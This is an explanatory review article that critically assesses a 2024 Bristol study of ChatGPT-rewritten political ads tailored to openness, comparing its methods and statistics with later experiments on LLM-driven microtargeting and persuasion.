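# Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky's study of AI-written political ads tailored to personality

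## How AI was used to write and score ads for a personality trait

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that people rate political ads as more persuasive when the wording fits their personality, and that ChatGPT can produce such wording automatically. The authors, two psychologists and a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, called the combination a "manipulation machine", a system that rewrites one political message for different personalities and checks the results without a human copywriter. They tested it on a single trait, openness to experience.

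Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people according to data about them. It involves two jobs, which Harukawa (2021) calls tailoring (writing a message to appeal to a specific audience) and targeting (delivering it only to that audience). Tailoring, or personalization, used to be slow and expensive. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, have made it cheap because they can write and rewrite messages on request.

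Psychologists commonly describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a scale, and most people are somewhere in the middle. In Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, the Bristol group described openness as a willingness to consider new ideas and to think in imaginative and unconventional ways. People low in openness are more comfortable with the familiar and traditional.

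Targeting voters by personality became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed the firm could sway voters by inferring their personality from online data and exploiting their individual psychological weaknesses. The firm folded in 2018, after several countries opened investigations. Simchon and colleagues write that its claims were "most likely exaggerated". Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, goes a little further, writing that later revelations suggested the firm lacked the abilities it claimed.

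Researchers can infer personality from online traces. In one well-known experiment, a program with access to 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. It is harder to establish whether a message written for that personality persuades better, and the evidence on this was mixed.

### The evidence before 2024

The main opposing evidence came from a large American project. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Participants were randomly assigned to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then answered questions about the candidates. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish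 from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the battleground states.

Simchon and colleagues cite Coppock and colleagues' project as failing to find any benefit from personalized ads over a generic message, which is written to persuade everyone and uses no information about the recipient. That goes too far, because Coppock and colleagues did not personalize any ads. They found that party and place made little difference to how people responded to the same ad. This gives microtargeters less to exploit, but it is not direct evidence about personality.

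In 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues made a better case for targeting with experiments that MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or a video ad about one of two policies, a US citizenship bill and universal basic income, to learn which ads worked on whom. They then compared the best ad overall, a random ad and an ad that a machine learning model had picked to suit the viewer, using over 5,000 people. Picking by a single attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Adding more attributes, up to four, brought no further benefit, and the effect of targeting differed a good deal between the two policies. The gain came from choosing among finished ads, whereas the Bristol team wanted to reword one ad for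 different readers.

The broadest support came from a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 702 experiments on messages that match people's motives, values or personality. Matching improved persuasion by r = 0.20 on average (r is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The Bristol paper quotes r = 0.17, the figure for messages matched to the person rather than the situation.

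That number supports the Bristol study less firmly than it seems to, because Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues counted changes in attitudes, intentions and behavior but expressly left out people's opinions of the message itself, which the Bristol team later collected. Matched messages beat generic ones by 0.17 and messages that clashed with people's motives by 0.30. Results also varied widely. For most outcomes, the plausible range for a new result extended to −0.20 or below, so a given attempt at matching may well backfire.

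The difference between those comparisons matters because the Bristol studies tested AI-written ads that fit the reader against ones that didn't. Part of any advantage may come from the poorly fitting ads reducing persuasion. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, later tried to separate the two effects in experiments on American adults. They found that appeals to the values of the opposing political side reduced persuasion more than appeals to those of the reader's own side increased it.

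In early 2024, Simchon and colleagues judged that the evidence had recently shifted in favor of microtargeting. Later experiments with LLMs, such as *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, did not support that judgment.

### A model that scores text by whom it attracts

To automate personalization, the team needed a way to tell whom a text would attract without asking anyone, and they had built one a year earlier. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trained two models on data from four Reddit communities where people post short fiction and others comment on it. These communities suited the team because they separate what users read (the stories) from what they write (the comments).

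The first model predicts personality from writing. The researchers had 1,105 users fill in a Big Five questionnaire, collected about 695,000 of their comments, and used most of this data to train a version of BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of words in context as numbers. For users left out of the training, the model's openness predictions correlated with their questionnaire scores at r = 0.39.

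The second model estimates personality from what people read. To build it, the researchers ran the first model on the comments of 10,050 Reddit users to estimate their openness. They paired each user with one story on which that user had commented favorably, converted the story into 1,536 numbers with BERT, and fitted a regression that predicts the reader's openness from those numbers. The users didn't have to answer a questionnaire because the researchers trained the second model on the first model's estimates. For an ad, the second model produces the ad openness score, an estimate of the openness of readers drawn to the ad's wording.

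It is a weak instrument. For openness, its predictions correlated at 0.15 with the first model's guesses. Against the questionnaire answers of 939 people from the original group the correlation was 0.10, so the predictions accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in people's openness. (Openness was one of the two traits that worked at all. For extraversion and conscientiousness the correlation with the questionnaire was about zero.)

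The authors reply that small correlations matter in the aggregate. *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, a set of 2025 slides by Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, compares r = 0.1 with the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose, which is r = 0.11. This is a reasonable defense of using the model to sort thousands of texts, but a weaker one when an experiment uses only ten ads, as each of the Bristol studies does.

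A test with human judges gives stronger evidence that the scores are meaningful. The team collected political ads from Facebook's Ad Library that had targeted UK users between December 2019 and December 2021 (1,552 ads in the 2024 paper) and scored them all. Fifty people then judged 20 ads from the top tenth of the scores and 20 from the bottom tenth, and they rated the high-scoring ads as clearly more open. So a model trained on readers of amateur fiction detects something that people recognize in political ads, at least at the extremes. The judges rated only how open the ads seemed, so the test doesn't show which readers the ads would persuade.

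The team used real ads from the scored pool in the first two studies of the 2024 paper, and had LLMs rewrite ads from the pool for the next two.

### The prompts, and what came back

Simchon and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, in February 2023). They began each prompt by briefly introducing the Big Five and explaining that people high in openness are "motivated to seek new experiences and to engage in self-examination", while people low in it are "more comfortable with familiar and traditional experiences". They then asked the model to rephrase the ad to appeal to people either high or low in openness, and ended the prompt with the original ad. They generated each version once.

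The ChatGPT prompt had one more instruction than the GPT-3 prompt: "Do not oversell, but make it slightly more persuasive" to people at the chosen end of the scale. If ChatGPT's rewrites work better than GPT-3's, the reason could be the stronger model or the longer prompt, and the study's design can't separate the two effects.

The group's Scientific American article gives the example of a Facebook ad that originally read, "Vaccines should be available to everyone, everywhere. Tell Boris Johnson to take action." The version for people high in openness opens with "Experience the extraordinary and join the global movement for universal access to vaccines!" and invites them to sign up. The version for people low in openness opens with "Protect yourself and your family", urges them to get their vaccines and "take the traditional approach", and ends by asking them to tell Johnson to act now. The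 authors do not say which of the two models wrote these versions.

Some of the difference is in style, including the words "experience" and "traditional", which come from the definition in the prompt. But the rewrites also change what the ad asks for. The original asks people to lobby the prime minister for universal access to vaccines. The high-openness version keeps that cause but leaves out Johnson and asks people to join a movement. The low-openness version mostly urges people to get vaccinated for the sake of their families. It mentions Johnson at the end, but it is no longer clear what he is supposed to do.

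So a reader who prefers one version may be responding to the cause, the argument or the requested action as much as to the tone. This is a particular problem with openness because Big Five traits predict political attitudes, as Simchon and colleagues note in the 2023 paper. A very open reader might prefer the first rewrite only because they care more about global access to vaccines. The 2024 paper attributes the persuasive gain to style, but a pair of ads like this one cannot support such a specific explanation.

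### Checking the rewrites

The authors ran the rewritten ads through their 2023 model to see whether the high-openness versions scored higher than the low-openness ones. On average they did, by very different margins: Cohen's d was 0.07 for GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14) and 0.51 for ChatGPT (0.44 to 0.57). Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of spread. The published test statistics fit a comparison within pairs, in which

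d = (average gap between an ad's two versions) / (standard deviation of those gaps).

If the gaps follow a bell curve, the high-openness version outscored its partner in about 53 of every 100 pairs from GPT-3, close to the 50 expected by chance, and in about 70 of every 100 from ChatGPT. Even ChatGPT missed fairly often by this measure, but the measure is so noisy that some of the misses may be scoring errors.

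The team used the same scores to choose which rewrites participants would see, picking the ten pairs from each LLM's output with the widest gap between the two versions. Participants therefore didn't see typical rewrites. This is a reasonable way to show what a campaign could do, because a campaign could automate the selection too. But choosing ten pairs out of several hundred fits poorly with the team's view that random variation between outputs is "likely inconsequential".

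The check relies on one weak model, so it needs outside support. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky validated a smaller sample of the rewrites with human raters. Because OpenAI's models are closed to inspection, they also repeated the algorithmic validation with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They reached similar conclusions.

### The links that were never joined

To work in a real campaign, an AI system would also have to identify each voter's personality and deliver the right version of the ad. The researchers automated neither step. They measured participants' openness with 12 items from the BFI-2, a standard personality questionnaire, which participants answered after rating the ads, rather than inferring it from their likes or reading. In the studies of AI-written ads, they randomly assigned each participant to the high-openness or low-openness version of each ad and calculated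 afterwards how well the ad matched the participant. Random assignment is good experimental practice, but it means the researchers never ran the full automated process.

A campaign would have to guess each person's personality, and each wrong guess would send someone the ad written for the opposite temperament. It is hard to say how much these errors would reduce persuasion. In the meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, the effect of matching was r = 0.17 when researchers measured the relevant characteristic directly and r = 0.14 when they inferred it from a stand-in such as group membership, a difference that was not statistically significant.

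## What the four studies measured and found

The four studies followed nearly the same procedure. Simchon and colleagues recruited UK participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Study 1a had 440 participants, and each of the others had about 800. Participants looked at ten ads laid out like Facebook posts and rated each one from 1 to 5 on six items. They then filled in the openness questionnaire. The session took about six minutes.

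Only the ads changed. Studies 1a and 1b used real Facebook ads, study 2a used GPT-3's rewrites, and study 2b used ChatGPT's.

The six items measure perceived persuasiveness, or how persuasive people say a message is. Two of them, "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad," appear in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used the same kind of scale. Someone can agree with both without changing their mind about vaccines or voting differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by LLMs, also notes that the Bristol team did not measure beliefs or behavior.

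### The matching score

To express how well an ad suits a person, the authors calculated

Matching = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

z is the number of standard deviations above or below average. The questionnaire measures a person's openness, and the team's 2023 text model estimates an ad's. A higher matching score means a worse match. The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so an ad that is too "open" for its reader counts as just as bad a fit as one that is not open enough.

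If a person whose openness is one standard deviation above average (+1) sees an ad that is also at +1, the score is |1 − 1| = 0, a perfect match. If they see an ad at −1, the score is |1 − (−1)| = 2. For a person of exactly average openness, both ads score 1, so the formula predicts no preference between them. Any benefit from sending people the right version therefore has to come from the minority whose openness is some distance from average.

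A "perfect match" is partly a convention, because the two openness scales measure different things. One summarizes what people say about themselves, while the other is a prediction about an ad's readers from a model trained on Reddit data. Standardizing both scales lines up the average person with the average ad, but it doesn't guarantee that an ad at +1 is aimed at people at +1. This matters little for whether open people prefer ads with high openness scores, but it matters more for the authors' calculation of what would happen if everyone received a perfectly matched ad.

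The authors then fitted a regression that predicts the rating from the matching score, with the person's openness and the ad's openness as separate predictors in case open people like all ads more or everyone likes high-openness ads more. The coefficient on the matching score, b, is the change in the rating for each additional unit of mismatch, so it should be negative if matching works.

| Study | Ads | Participants | b | 95% confidence interval | p |
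|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Human-written | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 | < 0.001 |
| 1b | Human-written | 803 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 | < 0.001 |
| 2a | GPT-3 | 803 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.0003 | 0.057 |
| 2b | ChatGPT | 804 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | < 0.001 |

The coefficient from study 1b means that the person at +1 should rate the ad at −1 lower than the ad at +1 by 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5, other things being equal. With the ChatGPT coefficient, the gap is 0.06 points.

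The AI-written ads showed less than half the effect of the human-written ones, even though the team had used only the rewrites with the widest gaps in openness scores, roughly the top 1 percent. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky describe "consistent efficacy across four studies". That description is generous for the GPT-3 ads, whose coefficient is close to zero and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.05).

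The human-written ads probably did better partly because they differed in more than style. In studies 1a and 1b, the researchers compared reactions to ten separate ads rather than to different wordings of the same ad, so an open person who preferred a high-openness ad may have cared more about its cause. In studies 2a and 2b, both versions came from the same original, which kept the subject roughly constant, although the vaccine example shows that a rewrite can also change the argument. The ChatGPT study is therefore the better test of tailored wording, and its smaller coefficient is probably closer to the effect of wording alone.

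The effect of matching is also small compared with other sources of variation in the ratings. Stafford plotted the paper's data to compare them in a newsletter post, *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. Participants differed greatly in how persuasive they found the ads in general. The ads differed less from one another, but still by far more than the effect of matching. A campaign can't do much about how receptive its voters are, but it can choose its ads. Stafford concludes that campaigners should worry more about persuading everyone than about fine-tuning ads for different groups.

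### The ad nobody saw

All four studies compared ads that matched a participant's personality with ads that matched it less well. In studies 1a and 1b, the researchers used ads they had not personalized, which happened to suit some participants better than others. In studies 2a and 2b, everyone saw only rewritten ads, not the originals. The studies therefore did not test the statement in the abstract that personalized ads "are more effective than nonpersonalized ads". Simchon and colleagues describe the result more accurately in Scientific American, where they write that people found the ads that matched their personality more persuasive "than those that mismatched".

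Suppose the matched version of an ad scores 3.0 on average and the mismatched version 2.8. If the original would have scored 2.7, rewriting improved the ad for both groups of readers, and matching improved it further. If the original would have scored 3.1, rewriting made the ad worse for both groups. The Bristol data are consistent with either possibility. For a campaign deciding whether to use personality targeting, the relevant comparison is with its best single ad. The GPT-4 experiment in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* did include nontargeted messages, and the tailored messages had no significant advantage over them.

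The matching formula suggests that a generic ad could be a strong competitor. As a rough illustration, not a result from the paper, suppose that people's openness follows a bell curve and that a generic ad sits at the average, 0. Its mean mismatch with the public is then 0.80. A campaign with two versions, at +1 and −1, that always sends the better-fitting one lowers the mean mismatch to 0.54. At ChatGPT's coefficient of −0.03, this improvement of 0.26 units comes to less than 0.01 points on the five-point scale. Much of the contrast in the experiments comes from people who received the wrong version, which can't happen with a single generic ad.

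The abstract's wording has nonetheless spread. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, reports that the tailored ads did better than "nonpersonalized or mismatched versions". Carrella and colleagues call their mismatched ads "non-targeted". Even Stafford, who thinks the effect is unimportant, describes it as the difference between personalized and non-personalized versions of an ad.

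### How certain the results are

The confidence intervals in the table are very narrow for studies of this size, partly because the authors appear to have counted each answer to each item as a separate observation. This would explain the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model has to estimate. Study 1a had only 440 participants but has 26,348 degrees of freedom, close to the 440 people × 10 ads × 6 items = 26,400 possible answers, less a few missing ones. For study 1b, 803 × 10 × 6 = 48,180, and subtracting seven estimated quantities gives exactly the published 48,173.

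Those seven quantities match the model the authors describe in the main text, which has four coefficients (a baseline, the person's openness, the ad's openness and the matching score) and three measures of spread (between people, between ads, and whatever is left over). The model includes "random intercepts" for people and ads, which means that each person has their own baseline, since some people rate everything highly, and so does each ad, since some ads are better liked.

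The analysis has no baseline for a particular person's reaction to a particular ad. Someone with a sick relative may give a vaccine ad high marks on all six items for reasons unrelated to openness. The analysis counts those marks as six independent pieces of evidence when they are closer to one, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

The published statistics allow a rough check on how much this could matter. In the extreme case, where each person's six answers about an ad are identical, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the reported one (the square root of 6). The t statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error and must exceed about 2 for significance, would then fall from 7.4 to 3.0 in study 1a and from 12.9 to 5.3 in study 1b, so both results would remain significant. For ChatGPT it would fall from 4.3 to 1.7, which is not significant. Real answers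 agree less than perfectly, so the proper correction is smaller. The ChatGPT result would lose significance if the six answers correlated at more than about 0.74 after allowing for the baselines, which is high but possible for items that all measure how much someone likes an ad.

The small number of ads is also a problem, including for the human-written ones. If one of the ten high- or low-openness ads attracts open people because of its subject, that accident will affect the ratings of all 800 participants, and recruiting more people won't remove it. Study 1b doesn't help much, because it repeated study 1a's procedure on new people, apparently with the same ten ads. The usual remedy is a "random slope", which lets the size of an effect differ between ads, so that the uncertainty depends on the number of ads as well as the number of ratings.

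Carrella and colleagues did add random slopes in the follow-up, and reported that the revised model performed better. In one of their studies, with 432 people, the interval for the matching score ran from −0.319 to −0.004, about eight times as wide as in study 1a, which had 440. The two models differ in other ways, so not all of the extra width comes from the slopes. Still, the wider interval is a reason to treat the 2024 paper's p-values as too low, and to put more weight on the direction of its results than on their precision.

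Simchon and colleagues also changed their analysis after preregistering it, that is, after publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. They had planned to sort ads into two classes, high and low openness, but instead used the continuous openness score, on which the matching score depends, because it simplified the model. They disclose the change, say that their hypotheses and target sample sizes stayed the same, and report that the original analyses in the supplement show "overall convergence" with the new ones. This is a reasonable way to handle a deviation, but the coefficients in the table still come from an analysis they did not plan in advance. For study 2a, where p = 0.057, a modest change of method could move the result across the 0.05 significance threshold.

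Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky give conflicting accounts of which studies they preregistered. In their open science statement they list 1a, 2b and 2a as preregistered, with a link for each, but in the next sentence they write that "Study 2b was not preregistered." One of the two mentions of 2b is presumably a mistake for 1b. The 2025 slides by Lewandowsky and colleagues describe all four studies as preregistered, which fits neither reading. The discrepancy matters because 2b is the only study in which AI-written ads produced a statistically significant result. A missing preregistration would matter little for 1b, a replication with a large effect.

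### From rating points to thousands of people

Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that their effects are "rather small" but argue that small effects become substantial at scale. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted how many would pass 3, the midpoint of the rating scale. They calculate that improving the fit between people and ads from the median mismatch to a perfect match would leave 2,490 more people in every 100,000 "persuaded due to the style". Going from the worst match to the best would raise that number to 11,405. They add that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections, so shifting a few thousand people in 100,000 could matter a great deal.

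"Persuaded" has an unusual meaning here, because a person whose rating rises from 2.9 to 3.1 counts as newly persuaded, while one whose rating rises from 1 to 2.9 does not. Neither person has said how they would vote. Yet readers may think of votes when they see the comparison with election margins, as Bernard did in his commentary when he wrote that in close elections "a small proportion of extra voters can make all the difference".

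In their experiments, Coppock and colleagues estimated the effect of a whole campaign ad at 0.7 percentage points, or 700 people in 100,000. It would be very surprising if adjusting an ad's style to the reader's openness won over three times as many voters as the whole ad.

It is also unclear which ads the 2,490 refers to. The authors give the figure when discussing automated microtargeting, but don't say there which study's coefficient they used. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, suggests that it refers to the human-written ads. The calculation uses an average rating of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.26, both based on Carrella and colleagues, who drew on the same pool of Facebook ads. It also assumes that ratings and openness scores follow bell curves, which puts the median mismatch at about 0.95.

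- With the coefficient from study 1b, removing the median mismatch raises the average rating by 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 points. The share of ratings above 3 goes from 40.6 to 43.0 percent, a gain of about 2,400 in 100,000.
- With the ChatGPT coefficient, the average rating rises by 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.029 points, and the gain is about 900 in 100,000.

The larger figure fits the same pattern. A gain of 11,405 in 100,000 would require the average rating to rise by about 0.38 points. At −0.08 per unit, that takes a mismatch of nearly five standard deviations, which is possible for a very unusual person and an ad at the opposite extreme. At −0.03, it takes more than twelve, which no realistic pairing would reach. So both published numbers probably describe real Facebook ads written by people, and the equivalent for ChatGPT's rewrites would be little more than a third as large.

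Neither scenario matches a choice a campaign faces. The 11,405 figure is measured against sending every voter the worst possible ad, which no campaign would do. The 2,490 figure requires a version of the ad for every level of openness and exact knowledge of each voter's personality. A more realistic campaign would have two versions and compare them with a single generic ad. The improvement of 0.26 units calculated earlier for that case comes to about 240 additional ratings above the midpoint per 100,000 by the same rough method, before allowing for mistakes in guessing people's personalities.

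## Why other experiments found little or no gain from personalization

Four months after the Bristol paper, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the University of Oxford published a larger experiment that did include a generic message. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, they asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts of the kind campaigns can find in voter databases: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote each person an argument on the spot, about 200 words long, for one of four policy positions. These concerned digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy.

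Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes. Others read one tailored to attributes they did not have, or a generic message, and a control group read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 to choose the arguments, tone and style that would make each message most persuasive. Everyone then answered five questions about the policy, so the researchers could measure attitude change rather than opinions of the message.

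On average across the four issues, the generic message raised support by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The gap between correct tailoring and the generic message could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a plausible range for the true difference from 3.6 points in favor of the generic message to 0.9 points in favor of tailoring. So the experiment doesn't show that tailoring does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

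The NATO results show that the measured benefit of tailoring depends on what the tailored messages are compared with. Correctly tailored messages raised support by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by only 0.96, a highly significant difference. If Hackenburg and Margetts had left out the generic message, as the Bristol team did, they would have reported a strong benefit from matching on this issue. But the generic message raised support by 8.37 points, more than either type of tailored message. It was also clearly more effective on China (11.94 points against 7.29), while on digital privacy the tailored messages did better, but not significantly. None of the messages worked on renewable energy, perhaps because most people already agreed.

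Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why tailoring messages to the reader didn't help. The best case for a policy may be the same for most people. GPT-4 may misrepresent what different groups believe. Or its training may have pushed it toward the most common view within each group, so that a message meant for one particular Democrat addresses a stereotype. Giving GPT-4 more attributes brought no significant improvement, and no single attribute worked better than the others, but these findings fit all three explanations and don't show which is right.

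### The dispute over thin data

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had published favorable evidence on personalized persuasion earlier that year, objected in a letter to the journal. They argued that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages, and that ten "simple sociodemographics" are a poor substitute for the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research. If they are right, a null result was likely.

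Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point. In their own check, people who read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to think it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They had told GPT-4 not to mention the attributes, because people dislike noticing that someone has targeted them. They rejected the second point, replying that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually hold data on these but rarely on psychological traits. They added that they had measured attitude change directly, unlike the Bristol team and Teeny and Matz's own study.

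The reply is convincing about what campaigns can do with the data they have. It doesn't settle whether tailoring to personality works, because nobody in the Oxford experiment received a message written for their personality. Hackenburg and Margetts didn't claim to have settled that question, and wrote that they expected other experiments to find advantages from personalization.

### Larger samples and a very small gain

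Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and views, a six-turn conversation in which it made its case, or a six-turn "motivational interview" in which it drew out the person's own reasons to reconsider. The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order, but the effects mostly fell between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for tailoring or conversation, and the motivational interview was often the weakest.

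They also analyzed the texts and found that the tailored messages differed measurably from the generic ones in presentation but made much the same core arguments. This weakens the objection that the model hardly personalized anything, although readers may not notice a difference that software can measure. The experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

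It took a much larger project to find one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- adding the participant's initial opinion, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt
- training models on conversations together with that information and nine demographic and political facts
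- using the same data to train a second model, which picked the most persuasive of several possible replies

On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

This is the most precise estimate of the benefit, and it is above zero. It is compatible with the earlier null results because neither team had enough participants to detect a half-point effect. The personal data included people's own explanations of their opinions, which are arguably more useful for changing those opinions than an openness score. Other changes had larger effects. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message added 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Each extra factual claim in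 a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. If that relationship is causal, using personal data had about the same effect as adding one or two claims.

### Where tailoring to personality did help

The best evidence that personalization does help comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), who ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write ads for iPhones, sneakers and a trip to Rome, as well as messages promoting exercise and climate action. They tailored the ads and messages to people's personality, their tendency to pursue gains or avoid losses, and their moral values, such as loyalty and fairness.

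Open people and extraverts fairly consistently preferred the ads written for their own personality trait. Matching on conscientiousness worked for iPhones but not for sneakers, and matching on agreeableness didn't work for either. Of the 33 effects the team tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Because a different team found the openness effect using different products, the Bristol finding is unlikely to be a quirk of ten Facebook ads.

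In one study, Matz and colleagues also included generic ads. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they already knew and had ChatGPT write ads for a trip to Rome and for sneakers, tailored to each person's most distinctive trait. Among the first ads people saw, the personalized Rome ads scored 0.43 points higher than the generic ones on a seven-point scale, and people who saw them said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For sneakers, neither difference was significant.

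Matz and colleagues found that a personality-tailored ad can beat a generic one, at least for a holiday. But the comparison was not very demanding, because ChatGPT wrote the generic ads from the prompt "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had asked for the most persuasive message possible. Matz and colleagues also compared their climate appeals only with one another, so they didn't test any political message against a generic one.

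Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, offer one explanation for the uneven results. They ran three studies with 618 people in China, who compared pairs of ads that GPT-4 had written for opposite ends of a personality trait. In the first study, on smartwatches and flu vaccines, matching worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic. The researchers then noticed that GPT-4 had changed the content of the ads. The smartwatch ad for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and included little about what it does.

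For the second study, they told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention, and matching effects appeared in nearly all the comparisons. In the third, which covered five new topics, they appeared in 16 of 18 comparisons. Each study used different people, so this was not a randomized test of the instruction. Still, the Bristol prompts contained no such instruction, and the rewritten vaccine ad drifted in the same way. A more careful prompt might therefore produce a larger effect from matching ads to openness than the Bristol team found with ChatGPT.

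Xu and colleagues also found that people of all personalities tended to prefer the extraverted ad for a music festival and the agreeable appeal for disaster relief. In the second study, participants as a whole preferred the vaccine ad written for people low in openness. The published effect sizes imply that even the more open half of the participants preferred it on average, though less strongly. A campaign that sent open people the ad written for them would therefore have sent them the ad they liked less on average, even though the matching effect was statistically significant.

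### How the experiments differ

| Study | Tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Mismatched ads | Ratings of the ad | Single message |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, motives, moral values | Mostly mismatched messages; generic ads in one study | Ratings, stated willingness to pay | Single message |
| Xu and colleagues | Personality | Mismatched messages | Comparative ratings | Single message |
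| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Mismatched and generic messages | Attitude change | Single message |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Attitude change | Single message and conversation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Initial opinion and reasons, demographics, politics | No personal data | Attitude change | Mainly conversation |

The researchers who tailored messages to personality all measured people's ratings of the messages or their stated intentions. Those who measured attitude change all tailored messages to demographic or political information. These studies therefore can't show whether personality is a better basis for tailoring or whether ratings and intentions are easier to shift than attitudes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by tailoring political messages to personality, comparing them with a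 strong generic message, and measuring opinions on the issue.

The choice of comparison is easier to assess, because Hackenburg and Margetts compared correct tailoring with both wrong tailoring and a generic message in one experiment. Correct tailoring scored 1.71 points higher than wrong tailoring and 1.37 points lower than the generic message, but neither difference is significant. The generic message did significantly better than wrong tailoring (p = 0.016), which suggests that a poor match can lose a campaign support. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals personalized for the wrong recipient also did worse than generic ones. The proposed explanation is that people find a message less relevant when it seems to address somebody else.

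### Ratings and changed minds

Simchon and colleagues anticipated the criticism that they had only collected ratings of how persuasive the ads seemed. Some researchers recommend measuring clicks instead, but Simchon and colleagues argued that clicks are a better measure of consumer behavior than of support for political ideas. They defended perceived persuasiveness by citing a meta-analysis in which it correlated with attitudes or intentions at r = 0.41.

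That is a respectable correlation, but it describes differences between people, while the Bristol conclusion concerns differences between messages. If everyone who already supports vaccination rates a vaccine ad highly and everyone who opposes it rates it poorly, ratings and attitudes will correlate strongly even if the ad changes nobody's mind. A campaign also can't use the correlation to choose between two ads, since the one that people rate higher may move them less. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also write, in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, that better views of a message do not necessarily bring attitude change. They asked 4,829 Americans about their policy views before and after reading, and found that untailored messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale.

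Carrella and colleagues, a group that includes Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, responded to the objection in 2025. They cited a randomized trial of anti-vaping ads by Ma and colleagues. The ads that participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later, and perceptions of the ads accounted for the whole effect. Carrella and colleagues also noted that their scale covers attitudes and intentions, which earlier research had found to reliably indicate which messages work. However, the scale covers attitudes toward the ad, not the policy.

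The vaping trial is good evidence against the claim that ratings are uninformative about messages. It supports the Bristol result less strongly, because that result depends on much finer distinctions. Rating differences of a few hundredths of a point have to show whether two versions of one ad work differently on different people.

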